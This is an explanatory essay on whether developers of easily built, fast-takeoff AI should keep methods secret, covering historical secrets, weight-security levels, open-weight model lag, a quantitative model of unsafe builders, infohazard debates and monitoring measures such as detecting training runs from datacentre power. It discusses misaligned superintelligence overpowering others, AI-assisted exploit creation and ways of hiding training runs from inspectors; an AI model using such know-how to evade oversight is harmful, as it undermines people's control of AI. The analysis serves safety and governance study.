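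Cryptography has examples of both short and long delays before outsiders rediscovered a secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three academics had published the same method in the late 1970s. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers, and outsiders didn't publish it until about 1990. Both secrets were ideas that needed no rare materials, so the difference suggests that it is hard to predict when someone else will have the same idea.

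### What people learn without being told the method

Conjecture's rules forbid employees to reveal even that the company uses a published technique to train networks faster. Revealing this could help outsiders, because researchers publish a great many techniques and outsiders don't know which ones are worth the trouble.

If advanced AI needs a new approach, someone has probably already proposed it and been ignored. An unknown person who names the right approach reveals little, because unknown people make such claims all the time, but a laboratory with a working system would reveal much more by naming its approach. The most valuable part of an AI secret may therefore be the evidence that an idea works, and a developer reveals some of that evidence whenever it demonstrates the system.

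Defensive information can reveal an attack in the same way. Software companies sometimes tell customers to block a certain kind of traffic until they install a fix, without explaining the flaw. The critic of secrecy thought this might keep the flaw secret for a couple of weeks, after which curious people usually find it. AI can now help them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

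### Protecting weights and protecting ideas

A model's weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, and a thief has to reach the machines that store them and copy all of that data. The owner can limit who has access to those machines and how much data leaves them. An idea may fit in a sentence, and a researcher who changes jobs still knows it.

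When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it described how it had built the model but held back the largest version for about nine months because it feared misuse. Two computer science graduates trained their own copy within six months. A critic of secrecy pointed out that withholding a network while publishing the methods behind it could do very little to slow other researchers.

RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for weights in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a laboratory can probably stop:

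1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attacks;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations;
5. the most capable states in their top-priority operations.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 and said it would protect the model's weights from most attackers. That claim did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so Anthropic was not claiming level 4. The scenario *AI 2027* put its fictional leading company at level 2 in early 2026. Both suggest that a determined state could probably steal a leading laboratory's weights, though neither is an independent audit.

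How much a theft matters depends on how much it saves the thief. Stealing the weights of a system like Grok 4 would save the thief the cost of its training run. But if a system costs $100,000 to train, a thief who knows the recipe hardly needs the weights. When AI is easy to build, the developer mainly has to protect the idea, and guarding its servers won't stop researchers from talking or leaving.

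It also matters who gets the idea. The critic expected that a major government with a serious interest in a small organisation's secrets would largely succeed in getting them. The other person in the discussion replied that many excellent researchers don't work for governments and still wouldn't have the idea, which would slow progress considerably. This is a good reason to keep an easily built system secret even after one state has stolen the method, since one additional builder is dangerous but publishing the method might add thousands.

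### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The best open models scored 8 points lower on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the delay had grown slightly since October 2025, when it was around three months.

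The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a longer but shrinking delay for cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the delay had been 6 to 10 months.

The four-month figure comes from 70 fairly narrow tasks, while the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested fewer of these networks and considers them weaker evidence. It also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made in April 2026 by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI used its own cyber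 index to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

Standard tests may miss part of the difference. The newsletter Interconnects points out that these tests use simple, uniform setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Another comparison found that the delay was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, although poor service from the companies hosting open models may have exaggerated the private result.

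These delays are measured from the closed model's release. If Kokotajlo is right that companies typically have a capability for three to nine months before announcing it, open models that come four months after the release arrive seven to thirteen months after the capability first existed.

A top laboratory's lead over its nearest closed rival can be much shorter than its lead over open-weight developers. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. The uncertainty in each score is far larger than these differences, so the three companies were practically level. A secret at one of them that held back every open-weight developer for months might have held back the other two companies for only weeks.

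None of this directly measures how long a decisive insight would stay secret, because the followers were building systems of a familiar kind. They could also read published research, use the leading closed models and sometimes train on their outputs. If the inventors of a new algorithm told nobody about it, they might have a lead of many years, or another group might already be testing the same algorithm.

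### A withheld method that a rival reproduced

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that more training and more thinking time improved the results. But it withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

About ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model. In January 2025, about four months after the announcement, it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method, so anyone could read how to build this kind of model. Epoch AI described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

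OpenAI had helped its competitors a lot by announcing which general approach worked and letting people use the product. DeepSeek also had expert staff and a strong model to start from. A project that hid its system altogether would be harder to reproduce, but it would have no sales to pay for the work.

### The theft of the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, America's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known attempt to keep a decisive technology secret. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Even so, several spies passed information to the Soviet Union. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos and described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in detail in 1945.

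The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years, but the programme still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A group that stole the recipe for an easily built AI would face no comparable delay unless the system needed a scarce stock of chips. Without that constraint, the four-year American lead is a poor guide to how long the group would need to use the recipe.

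Secrecy itself helped alert the Soviets. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that one was possible, and within weeks Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme.

Withholding information did sometimes work. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists had tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. The missing paper probably contributed to their slow progress, although the German programme had many other problems.

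The Americans also overestimated their remaining lead. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test was weeks away. An AI laboratory that hadn't noticed a theft could also overestimate its lead, and plan safety work that it no longer had time to do.

### Whether the know-how is already widespread

A secret protects nothing if other groups already have the information. One argument on the forum LessWrong is that this may be largely true of AGI, because competent researchers already know roughly which designs to try, even if no one has a complete recipe. On this view, most of them trail the leaders because they lack computing power or the intention to build such a system.

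One example in the argument is long-term memory. A developer who wants an AI to keep track of a project for months could have it summarise past work, search its own notes, train on longer tasks or periodically train its weights on its own history. All of these methods are public, and some combination of them might be enough. The person making the argument says they saw a plausible route to general autonomous AI by 2021, and that some experts saw one by 2017. In the simplest case, developers could imitate evolution in a huge simulated environment, which would take little code but an enormous amount of computation.

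If this is right, the discovery rate is already high, and falling computing costs will let more groups act on what they know. Under this argument, secrecy would still slow them somewhat. In its rough ranking, theft, leaks and released models help followers most, followed by training on a leading model's outputs. Published papers rank lower, below cheaper computing, so a laboratory that stopped publishing but had poor security would remain exposed to the theft and leaks that help followers most.

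Someone can know a list of promising ideas without knowing which combination works. The evidence is also partly a personal recollection from someone who says they have never worked on advancing frontier AI, and people often remember their successful predictions better than their failed ones. Many researchers have wrongly expected a particular approach to produce general AI. The argument is strongest if general AI is developed from today's language models. It has little bearing on the undiscovered brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

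### What secrecy costs

In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its new research private unless someone explicitly decided to publish it. MIRI feared that work on safety might also reveal how to build more powerful AI. A defender of the policy said it was meant to let researchers think freely even when they were uneasy about publishing, and that results everyone thought harmless could be published without any bureaucracy.

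The critic of secrecy thought the policy would hurt MIRI more than its adversaries. Small groups concerned about AI risk are good at changing course and building on one another's ideas. Under secrecy, MIRI's ideas would reach its allies slowly and through rumour, because MIRI couldn't know in advance who needed them. A large institution that obtained one of MIRI's secrets could spread it internally much faster. MIRI would also find it harder to persuade others of a danger if it couldn't give its reasons.

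Other critics worried about accountability, since donors can't easily tell whether a group that claims to have dangerous insights really has them. People also reported that MIRI's confidentiality rules had nearly paralysed some of those affected. Defenders replied that secrecy works well for many organisations. MIRI said in 2020 that the research it had begun under the policy had largely failed, but that doesn't show that secrecy was the cause, since many open research programmes fail too.

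The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a more general case against secrecy in his 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness". He argued that people on a secret project can't easily ask outside experts to settle a technical dispute, so whoever has more influence tends to decide it. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption from the people who might stop them. He thought these problems grow over time, until a secretive country falls behind an open one.

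Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. When an open society suddenly has to hide a project, its staff still have the habits they learned in open science, and the emergency gives them a reason to behave well. This might explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded. The same effect would help an AI laboratory that published for years and became secretive only near the end.

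One reply to Kantrowitz was that his essay offers few examples. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing, and the NSA and many defence contractors have done secret work for decades without obviously getting much worse. Those who replied generally accepted that secrecy has drawbacks but questioned whether they keep growing. If the drawbacks stay constant, a government or company could reasonably accept them for as long as the secret is valuable.

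For a hard takeoff, the constant drawbacks of secrecy may be the more important ones, because the final secret might last only months. Conjecture wrote that most ideas are not solutions and are useful only because they help other people think. A safety team that can't share such ideas will probably work more slowly.

### Comparing the durations

A secret has to outlast both the remaining safety work and the takeoff. If D is the time before another builder could run the same system, S is the safety work still to be done and T is the length of the takeoff, the developer needs

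D ≥ S + T.

The takeoff counts because the first AI may be unable to protect anyone from a second one until the takeoff is over. The table shows the time left for safety work (D − T) for several possible values of D.

| How long the secret lasts | Where a similar delay occurred | Left before a three-week takeoff | Left before a two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Release dates of leading closed models, February 2026 | None | None |
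| 4 months | Open-weight models, early 2026 | About 14 weeks | None |
| 4 years | Soviet atomic bomb | Almost 4 years | 2 years |
| 15 years | Differential cryptanalysis | Almost 15 years | 13 years |

A developer that can keep its AI secret for four months can easily hide a three-week takeoff, but not two years of safety research beforehand. A hard takeoff therefore helps a developer that has nearly finished its safety work, but it does little for one that hasn't solved the control problem, because that developer needs most of its time before takeoff starts.

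Secrecy can also increase S. Suppose the safety work takes 12 months with outside help and 20 months without it, and the secret lasts 18 months. The developer has enough time only if it can get that help without revealing the recipe, perhaps by letting trusted researchers test the system under supervision.

D ends when the first careless builder is ready, which is usually sooner when AI is easy to build. If the first AI can't stop later builders or defend people against their systems, the secret would have to last beyond that AI's takeoff, until someone else could provide that protection.

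The developer can reduce S by doing safety work before it finds the decisive recipe and has a secret to keep. This early work doesn't use up any of its lead, and the developer can usually do it openly. For example, a developer with a four-month lead and a three-week takeoff would have enough time if no more than 14 weeks of safety work remained when it found the recipe.

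## The argument that secrecy and openness make no difference

If thousands of other groups could build the same system, even 14 weeks of safety work is too long, because the first careless group might finish its system within days, however well the developer guarded its files. This reasoning leads easily to the view that disclosure policy makes no difference when AI is easy to build and takeoff is hard.

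### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Many groups can find the recipe without help.
2. Many groups can carry it out.
3. Takeoff is too fast for anyone to correct a mistake once it has begun.
4. An unsafe version is easier to build than a safe one.

If all four are true, some group will soon build an unsafe system whether or not any particular developer publishes. The developer's choice affects only when the system is built and who builds it.

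Byrnes accepts every premise except the first. The brain-like AI in *Foom & Doom 1* would be cheap to build and quick to take off, but he thinks the method is hard to find. He expects that once such an AI is good enough to help with safety research, inventing superintelligence will be much easier than making it safe. He still thinks disclosure matters, because takeoff would become "very much sharper still if word gets out" about how such an AI works.

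Bergal's scenario doesn't depend on the first premise either, because people in it could get the software from organisations that fail to keep it secret. The LessWrong argument that the know-how is already widespread supports the first premise, but it is mostly about systems developed from today's language models, which very few groups can afford to train. Each premise is plausible for some kind of AI, but the conclusion follows only if all four are true of the same kind.

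### A model of the first builder

A small model shows how many groups the argument needs. Suppose N groups could carry out the recipe, and each finds it at a constant rate of λ per year. Any group that finds it immediately builds an unsafe system, which nobody can stop. Meanwhile someone is working on a safe system that will protect everyone, and needs S years to finish. The chance that no group builds an unsafe system first is

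e^(−NλS).

Suppose the safety work takes three years, and each group has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding the recipe under openness and a 0.1 per cent chance under secrecy. These rates are invented.

| Groups | Chance that safety comes first, openness | Chance that safety comes first, secrecy | Average wait for an unsafe system, openness | Average wait for an unsafe system, secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
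| 5 | 86% | 98.5% | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 5% | 74% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1,000 | About 0% | 5% | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10,000 | About 0% | About 0% | 4 days | 5 weeks |

Secrecy matters most with about 85 groups, where it adds 70 percentage points to the chance that the safety work finishes first. It matters less with five groups, because the safety work will probably finish first anyway, and with 10,000, because the safety work almost certainly won't finish first even with secrecy.

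The middle range, where the choice between secrecy and openness matters, depends on how much safety work remains. If that work takes three months instead of three years, finishing it first is no longer hopeless with 1,000 groups. The chance that safety comes first is then 8 per cent under openness and 78 per cent under secrecy.

The choice between secrecy and openness can also make little difference with far fewer groups. Suppose the recipe is so obvious that secrecy lowers each group's annual chance of success only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. With 100 groups working for three years, secrecy then raises the chance that none succeeds from 5 to 7 per cent. Someone who calls secrecy futile may mean that there are too many builders or that withholding the recipe hardly slows them down. A developer could believe either without believing the other.

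Openness may also shorten the safety work by bringing in outside help. In the model, publishing is better if it shortens S by a larger factor than it raises λ, regardless of the number of groups. If publishing makes discovery ten times as fast, it has to cut three years of safety work to less than four months. If it makes discovery only about a tenth faster, saving four months is enough. So if the recipe is obvious, a developer has a reason to publish whatever helps with safety, as long as there are few enough groups for the help to arrive in time.

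### How many groups could find it

The conclusion reverses if the recipe is easy to carry out but hard to find, as with the bomb made from Model T parts. Suppose 10,000 groups could follow a recipe, but each has a 0.001 per cent chance per year of discovering it. One careful developer has already found it and needs three years to make the system safe. If the developer says nothing, there is a 74 per cent chance that nobody else finds the recipe in time. If it publishes, thousands of groups can start that day, and that chance falls close to zero.

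In both this example and the last row of the table, 10,000 groups could build the system, but secrecy is decisive in one and useless in the other. Evidence that AI is getting cheaper to build therefore can't show that secrecy is futile. Secrecy may even matter more as AI gets cheaper to build, because a published recipe would help every additional group able to carry it out.

It is hard to count the groups that could find the recipe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With 72 groups and the invented rates, safety would have a 12 per cent chance of coming first under openness and an 81 per cent chance under secrecy. But some of these programmes may have no realistic chance of building AGI, and a group that succeeds might not have been counted.

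People who already know an idea may also overestimate how many others would find it, because ideas tend to look obvious afterwards. *Needed* (Kosoy, 2020) called for shared rules on which AI results to publish, and one researcher replied that even fairly basic insights are hard to find without knowing what to look for. The researcher cited the long gap between the earliest papers on neural networks and backpropagation, the method developers use to train them. The researcher also described stumbling on concepts while working on a theory of learning that three well-chosen sentences from a time traveller would have revealed months earlier.

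According to the same reply's estimate, the chance of rediscovery grows roughly with the number of people working on the problem, as it does in the model. But groups aren't fully independent. If they all read the same papers and share the same wrong assumption, a thousand of them may be no more likely to find the recipe than a few dozen. Once someone corrects the assumption publicly, many of them may find the recipe within weeks.

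A developer can't know how many groups could find the recipe, and this uncertainty favours secrecy. Suppose a developer is 80 per cent sure that 10,000 groups could find it at the rates in the table, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that only 100 could. Averaged over both cases, safety comes first 15 per cent of the time under secrecy and 1 per cent under openness. The policy makes no difference in the likelier case, so the developer should choose it mostly for the less likely one.

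The same reasoning could favour openness if, in the less likely case, publication greatly shortened the safety work. Being fairly sure that either secrecy or openness would be futile is a poor reason to choose the other.

### Builders who wait and mistakes people can correct

In the model, every group that finds the recipe uses it immediately. If nine out of ten decide not to run the system until it is safe, 1,000 groups are only as dangerous as 100. The chance of safety coming first then rises from about 0 to 5 per cent in one case and from about 5 to 74 per cent in the other.

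The same thing happens if takeoff is slow enough for people to stop nine out of ten unsafe systems before they do lasting harm. In both cases secrecy becomes far more useful, because there are now few enough dangerous builders that a delay can last until the safety work is done. Measures that restrain builders can therefore make secrecy more useful, until so few careless builders remain that the safety work would probably finish first even without secrecy.

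A group will hesitate only if it recognises the danger, and Byrnes doubts that the relevant researchers will recognise it. Almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in safe-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince their colleagues and regulators. He thinks AGI will come mainly through the work of such researchers, who experiment with toy models and publish the results. If he is right, open publication is already bringing the decisive recipe closer.

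Byrnes is also pessimistic about correcting mistakes. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up what he calls "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that a dangerous AI would need in order to grow explosively, such as profitable trades nobody has made and poorly secured chips nobody has hacked. Byrnes replies that a far more capable AI would see opportunities that weaker ones had missed. He thinks that even if people ran moderately capable AIs all over the world for five years, the first superintelligence could still outbid or crush them.

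His reply is convincing if the last step in ability is as large as he expects. But if each new system is only slightly better than the ones already defending against it, it will find less that they have missed.

The fourth premise can fail too. If the control problem is so easy that a safe system takes no longer to build than an unsafe one, S is zero and the chance of losing control is zero under either policy. Disclosure may still matter politically, because Dr. Evil could then use the recipe too.

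### The recipe for a consumer graphics card

The hardest case for openness is a recipe that anyone can follow but nobody can make safe. It came up in a LessWrong debate about infohazards, or information that could cause harm if it spread. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* (MadHatter, 2023) started from two rules of thumb. One was the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and the other was that nothing can be all that dangerous if literally everyone knows how it works.

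MadHatter inferred from the first rule that a secret is stable only when nobody, one person or everybody knows it. The second rule implied that keeping a secret within a group makes nobody safer and only gives the group an advantage over everyone else. MadHatter concluded that anyone who has dangerous information and strongly suspects that another person has it too is obliged to make it public, after telling their local government.

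Byrnes agreed that the second rule was the crux and pointed out that MadHatter hadn't argued for it. He asked whether an expert would be obliged to publish an easy way to run a misaligned AGI, one that doesn't share its makers' goals, on a consumer graphics card if the expert had no idea how to align it. He asked the same about a way to make deadly new viruses with ordinary equipment and a cheap way to enrich uranium with car parts.

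MadHatter answered that every process has a step that limits its speed, and that governments can regulate any such step if they really want to. MadHatter therefore thought it very unlikely that a technology could both destroy humanity and be impossible to regulate. On this view, if a bad person has dangerous information, a larger coalition of states with the same information stops them.

That answer is harder to defend if the AI can be built with a graphics card. Millions of people already own one and lack only the method, which publication would give them. A state could try to control the cards, but it would first have to find them. Telling only governments about the method would give them some time to do that.

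The two then argued mostly about the virus. MadHatter suggested waiting 90 days before publishing, as computer security researchers usually do to give a software company time to fix a flaw. Byrnes imagined the American public health agency replying that it had worked on defences against new pandemics for decades and wouldn't finish soon. He couldn't see why anyone would want to publish after 90 days, or ever. MadHatter became less certain and settled on "90 days plus or minus a few decades".

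*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) helps explain why the 90-day rule transfers badly to AI. Whether publication reduces misuse depends on, among other things, how much protection costs and how many actors could reproduce the research without it. The paper concludes that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. A software company can usually repair its own product within a few months, but nobody can send out a repair for a misaligned AGI running on strangers' computers, at least until somebody solves the control problem.

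When the discussion returned to AI, MadHatter claimed that everyone already had access to the necessary data, computing power and algorithms. Byrnes asked why, in that case, human-level AI didn't exist yet. MadHatter blamed failures of coordination and predicted that if everyone released what they knew, human-level AI would arrive within months. That prediction undermines the claim that secrecy is futile, because if openness would speed it up that much, the secrecy of 2023 was holding it back.

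MadHatter also thought the safest course was to solve alignment and AI together and post both solutions within a few days of each other. Byrnes would have less reason to object to that plan, but it differs from the graphics card case, in which the discoverer has no solution to alignment.

A later review of *My Mental Model of Infohazards* rebuilt the argument by distinguishing hard infohazards from soft ones. A hard infohazard reliably causes a catastrophe that nothing can mitigate, while people can reduce the risk from a soft one. The reviewer assumed that secrets always get out, so if any hard infohazards exist, humanity is already doomed without knowing it. The reviewer therefore concluded that someone who can't tell which kind they have found should act as though it is soft, and favoured telling those who could reduce the danger before telling everyone.

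In its purest form, the irrelevance argument treats a secret that will eventually get out as if it were already out. But a recipe whose dangers nothing can mitigate this year may be manageable in ten years, after more safety research. When someone first finds the recipe, whether the hazard is hard or soft depends partly on how long the recipe stays secret.

### What a delay is worth

With 1,000 groups in the model, secrecy extends the average wait for an unsafe system from five weeks to a year, but it hardly changes the chance that safety comes first. The case therefore still counts as policy-irrelevant, even though about eight billion people would get the extra time and most of them would presumably want it.

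A delay can also improve the odds, because the model's three years of safety work are only an estimate. If the safety problem takes ten months to solve, an extra year is enough. Byrnes would prefer AGI to arrive later, other things being equal, because safety research is making progress but is nowhere near ready.

He thinks that once somebody has the method, secrecy might realistically stretch takeoff by months but not by years. To do this, one group would have to keep its algorithms very secret, be far ahead of everyone else, and spend its lead testing the system in small steps. Secrecy would rule out public evaluation of the risks and most outside safety research, so the group would have to work largely on its own during those months. A later takeoff might also start in a world with more idle chips, which could make it faster.

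When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, many prominent researchers criticised the decision. According to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), one of them, Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Two graduates made a copy within six months, which supports the critics. But GPT-2 couldn't have caused a catastrophe, so the episode doesn't show how much a six-month delay would matter for a system that could.

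### One developer's silence and a shared rule

A developer might accept all this and still think its own silence is pointless because someone else will publish. Suppose ten laboratories have the same method, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. The method then has a 35 per cent chance of staying private. If one laboratory becomes certain to keep quiet, that chance rises to 39 per cent. If all ten become 99 per cent likely to keep quiet, it rises to 90 per cent. A rule that all the laboratories kept could therefore still work, even though one laboratory's silence makes little difference.

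Kosoy wanted a shared policy partly because she worried that each researcher could act reasonably alone and still contribute to a bad result for everyone. She expected AI safety researchers to publish most of their work as long as no single group was likely to reach safe AGI by itself. She thought the reasons for secrecy would become stronger near the end, when one group might manage it.

Kosoy had no way to enforce such a policy and meant it to be voluntary. Researchers who promised to follow it might be trusted with more unpublished work. One commenter recommended that researchers at least talk to several senior colleagues before publishing, because otherwise the person with the laxest standards decides for everyone. Consultation prevents this within an organisation, but the organisation with the laxest standards can still publish.

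Another commenter objected that AI safety researchers shouldn't write the rules without the wider AI community, whose work the rules were partly about. Kosoy answered that she wanted rules for her own research and that of others who shared her concerns, and that the wider AI community was the very group she wanted to withhold things from. Rules for this smaller group are easier to agree on, but if most of the groups that might find a recipe don't follow them, those groups will go on publishing.

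One participant proposed a test for what to publish, which treats AI development as a race between progress in safety and progress in capabilities, each with an unknown threshold. A result that advances both in the usual proportion brings the finish closer without changing which threshold is reached first, so researchers should publish a result only if it helps safety more than usual relative to capabilities. Kosoy replied that this test is too lenient for a group whose results usually pass it easily, because such a group does better to withhold a result that barely passes and publish only the rest. She added that if the world is heading for failure on average, getting there faster also leaves less room for good luck.

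One LessWrong post proposed a much stricter rule, urging researchers to share practically all their ideas about AI only in private conversations with trusted colleagues. It argued that far more people are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than to build a safe one, so publishing an idea usually helps the larger group more. It also argued that an idea already being out is no excuse for spreading it further, comparing this to helping a ship that has 85 per cent sailed get to 87 per cent.

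A commenter used the same imbalance to argue for publishing. If more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally able, even moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities work by less than 10 per cent. If not publishing halved the speed of safety research, it would do far more harm than good. In the model with 100 groups, lowering λ by a tenth to represent slower capabilities work, and doubling S to represent slower safety work, cuts the chance that safety comes first from 5 per cent to about half of 1 per cent.

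The reply's weak point is its assumption that safety researchers' ideas are no more useful to capabilities than anyone else's. Another participant cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It came out of safety research and helped OpenAI turn text predictors into a popular product. The commenter doubted that it had made that much difference. An idea that supplied the missing piece of an easily built system would matter far more than the average result, so the calculation is a better guide to routine safety papers than to such an idea.

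*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a narrower rule for when researchers disagree about which ideas are dangerous. An "exfohazard" is information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if widely known. Researchers wouldn't spread information they had learned only from other safety researchers if it was dangerous on those researchers' view of the risk, even if they disagreed with that view. A critic called this a terrible policy if it gave a veto to people unconnected with the research, since some people think everything is dangerous. The rule would protect against one person's bad judgement, but the most fearful person could stop useful work.

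Rules about secrecy can also draw attention to the secret. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article by the activist Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together largely from public sources, including an encyclopedia. The government's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had already printed some of the supposedly secret data. Trying to censor the article also convinced many people that Morland was at least partly right.

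The commenter who brought up Morland thought AI researchers had an option that the government lacked. Most AI papers get very little attention because so many appear, so a researcher could publish a mildly risky result without promoting it, perhaps under a pseudonym. Colleagues could still find and discuss it, while most people who might misuse it would never notice. Another participant warned that software that compares writing styles might later reveal who wrote such papers. AI systems that can read every paper in the field would further weaken this protection, because they could find the neglected result without anyone pointing it out.

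## Measures that restrict builders instead of information

Public instructions for building a dangerous AI are harmless if almost no one can follow them, or if someone can stop the resulting system. The argument that disclosure makes no difference assumes that neither condition holds, so its conclusion could be avoided by making either one true. Governments could monitor potential builders, control the chips or ban the research. A careful project that finished first could also try to protect everyone else.

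### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined that Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery. This resembles the Model T bomb, but Bostrom also considered what the discoverer might do next. Szilard would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would speculate about the danger, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. If glass were banned, existing panes would still be available for years.

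Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
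- No mechanism reliably solves problems that require states to cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He didn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He considered four general responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He found the first two insufficient. He thought that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but he favoured slowing the dangerous kinds and speeding up the protective ones. He expected changing motives to help surprisingly little. If half of the people who want to destroy the world changed their minds, he guessed that the risk from easy weapons might fall by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some weapons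 would be so powerful that one user would be enough.

Hardly anyone would want to blow up a city, even if nuclear weapons were easy to build. If AI were easy to build, probably many more people would build an unsafe one because they wrongly thought it was safe. These builders may also be easier to stop. A company that hopes to make money has a reason to give up a project that could send its directors to prison, while a person who wants to destroy the world may not care about that risk.

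### Policing everyone

Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might require. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and software would scan the recordings for suspicious activity. If it detected any, an officer would look at the video and could send the police. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

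Under such a system, the premise that many groups can carry out the recipe would no longer hold, because the police would interrupt them. The system would have to cover the whole world, since a single state that refused to watch its citizens could become a haven for builders. This is why Bostrom thought some dangers would require global governance as well as policing. The system would also have to exist before anyone started building. He expected it to take many years to set up, but there might be only hours or days of warning. States could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he accepted that even this would make oppression more likely.

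The main objection is that such measures could enable oppression. Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. He left open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) was more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

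Universal surveillance could raise the chance of keeping control of AI, but it could also enable a permanent world tyranny, which would be a failure to solve the political problem. It might therefore raise the chance of a good outcome by less, or not at all. The case for surveillance is strongest if easily built AI is both likely and impossible to control by milder means, but nobody has shown either.

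Camera surveillance might work badly against AI. A camera can recognise someone wiring a battery to a metal object between sheets of glass, but someone training a neural network at home just types some code and leaves a computer running, as many people do for harmless reasons. To distinguish dangerous training from harmless activity, the surveillance software would need a fairly exact description of the recipe, which would make the software worth stealing. Nobody could write that description until someone had found the recipe.

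### Finding large training runs

Controls on hardware would intrude far less than policing, because they needn't affect anyone who doesn't own a lot of specialised chips. Like policing, they would undermine the premise that groups who know the recipe for a dangerous system can build it. If the system needs thousands of chips and governments know where the chips are, most of those groups can't.

The supply of AI chips is unusually easy to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in these chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Large data centres are also easier to monitor because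 they use a lot of land and electricity.

An inspector who has found a data centre still has to work out whether it is training models or only running existing ones, which may be harmless. Training repeats the same steps, so its power consumption has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and the only one that worked well greatly increased the computation needed to train the model. The method hasn't been tested this way in a real data centre run by a hostile operator, and it requires a meter at a site that inspectors already know about.

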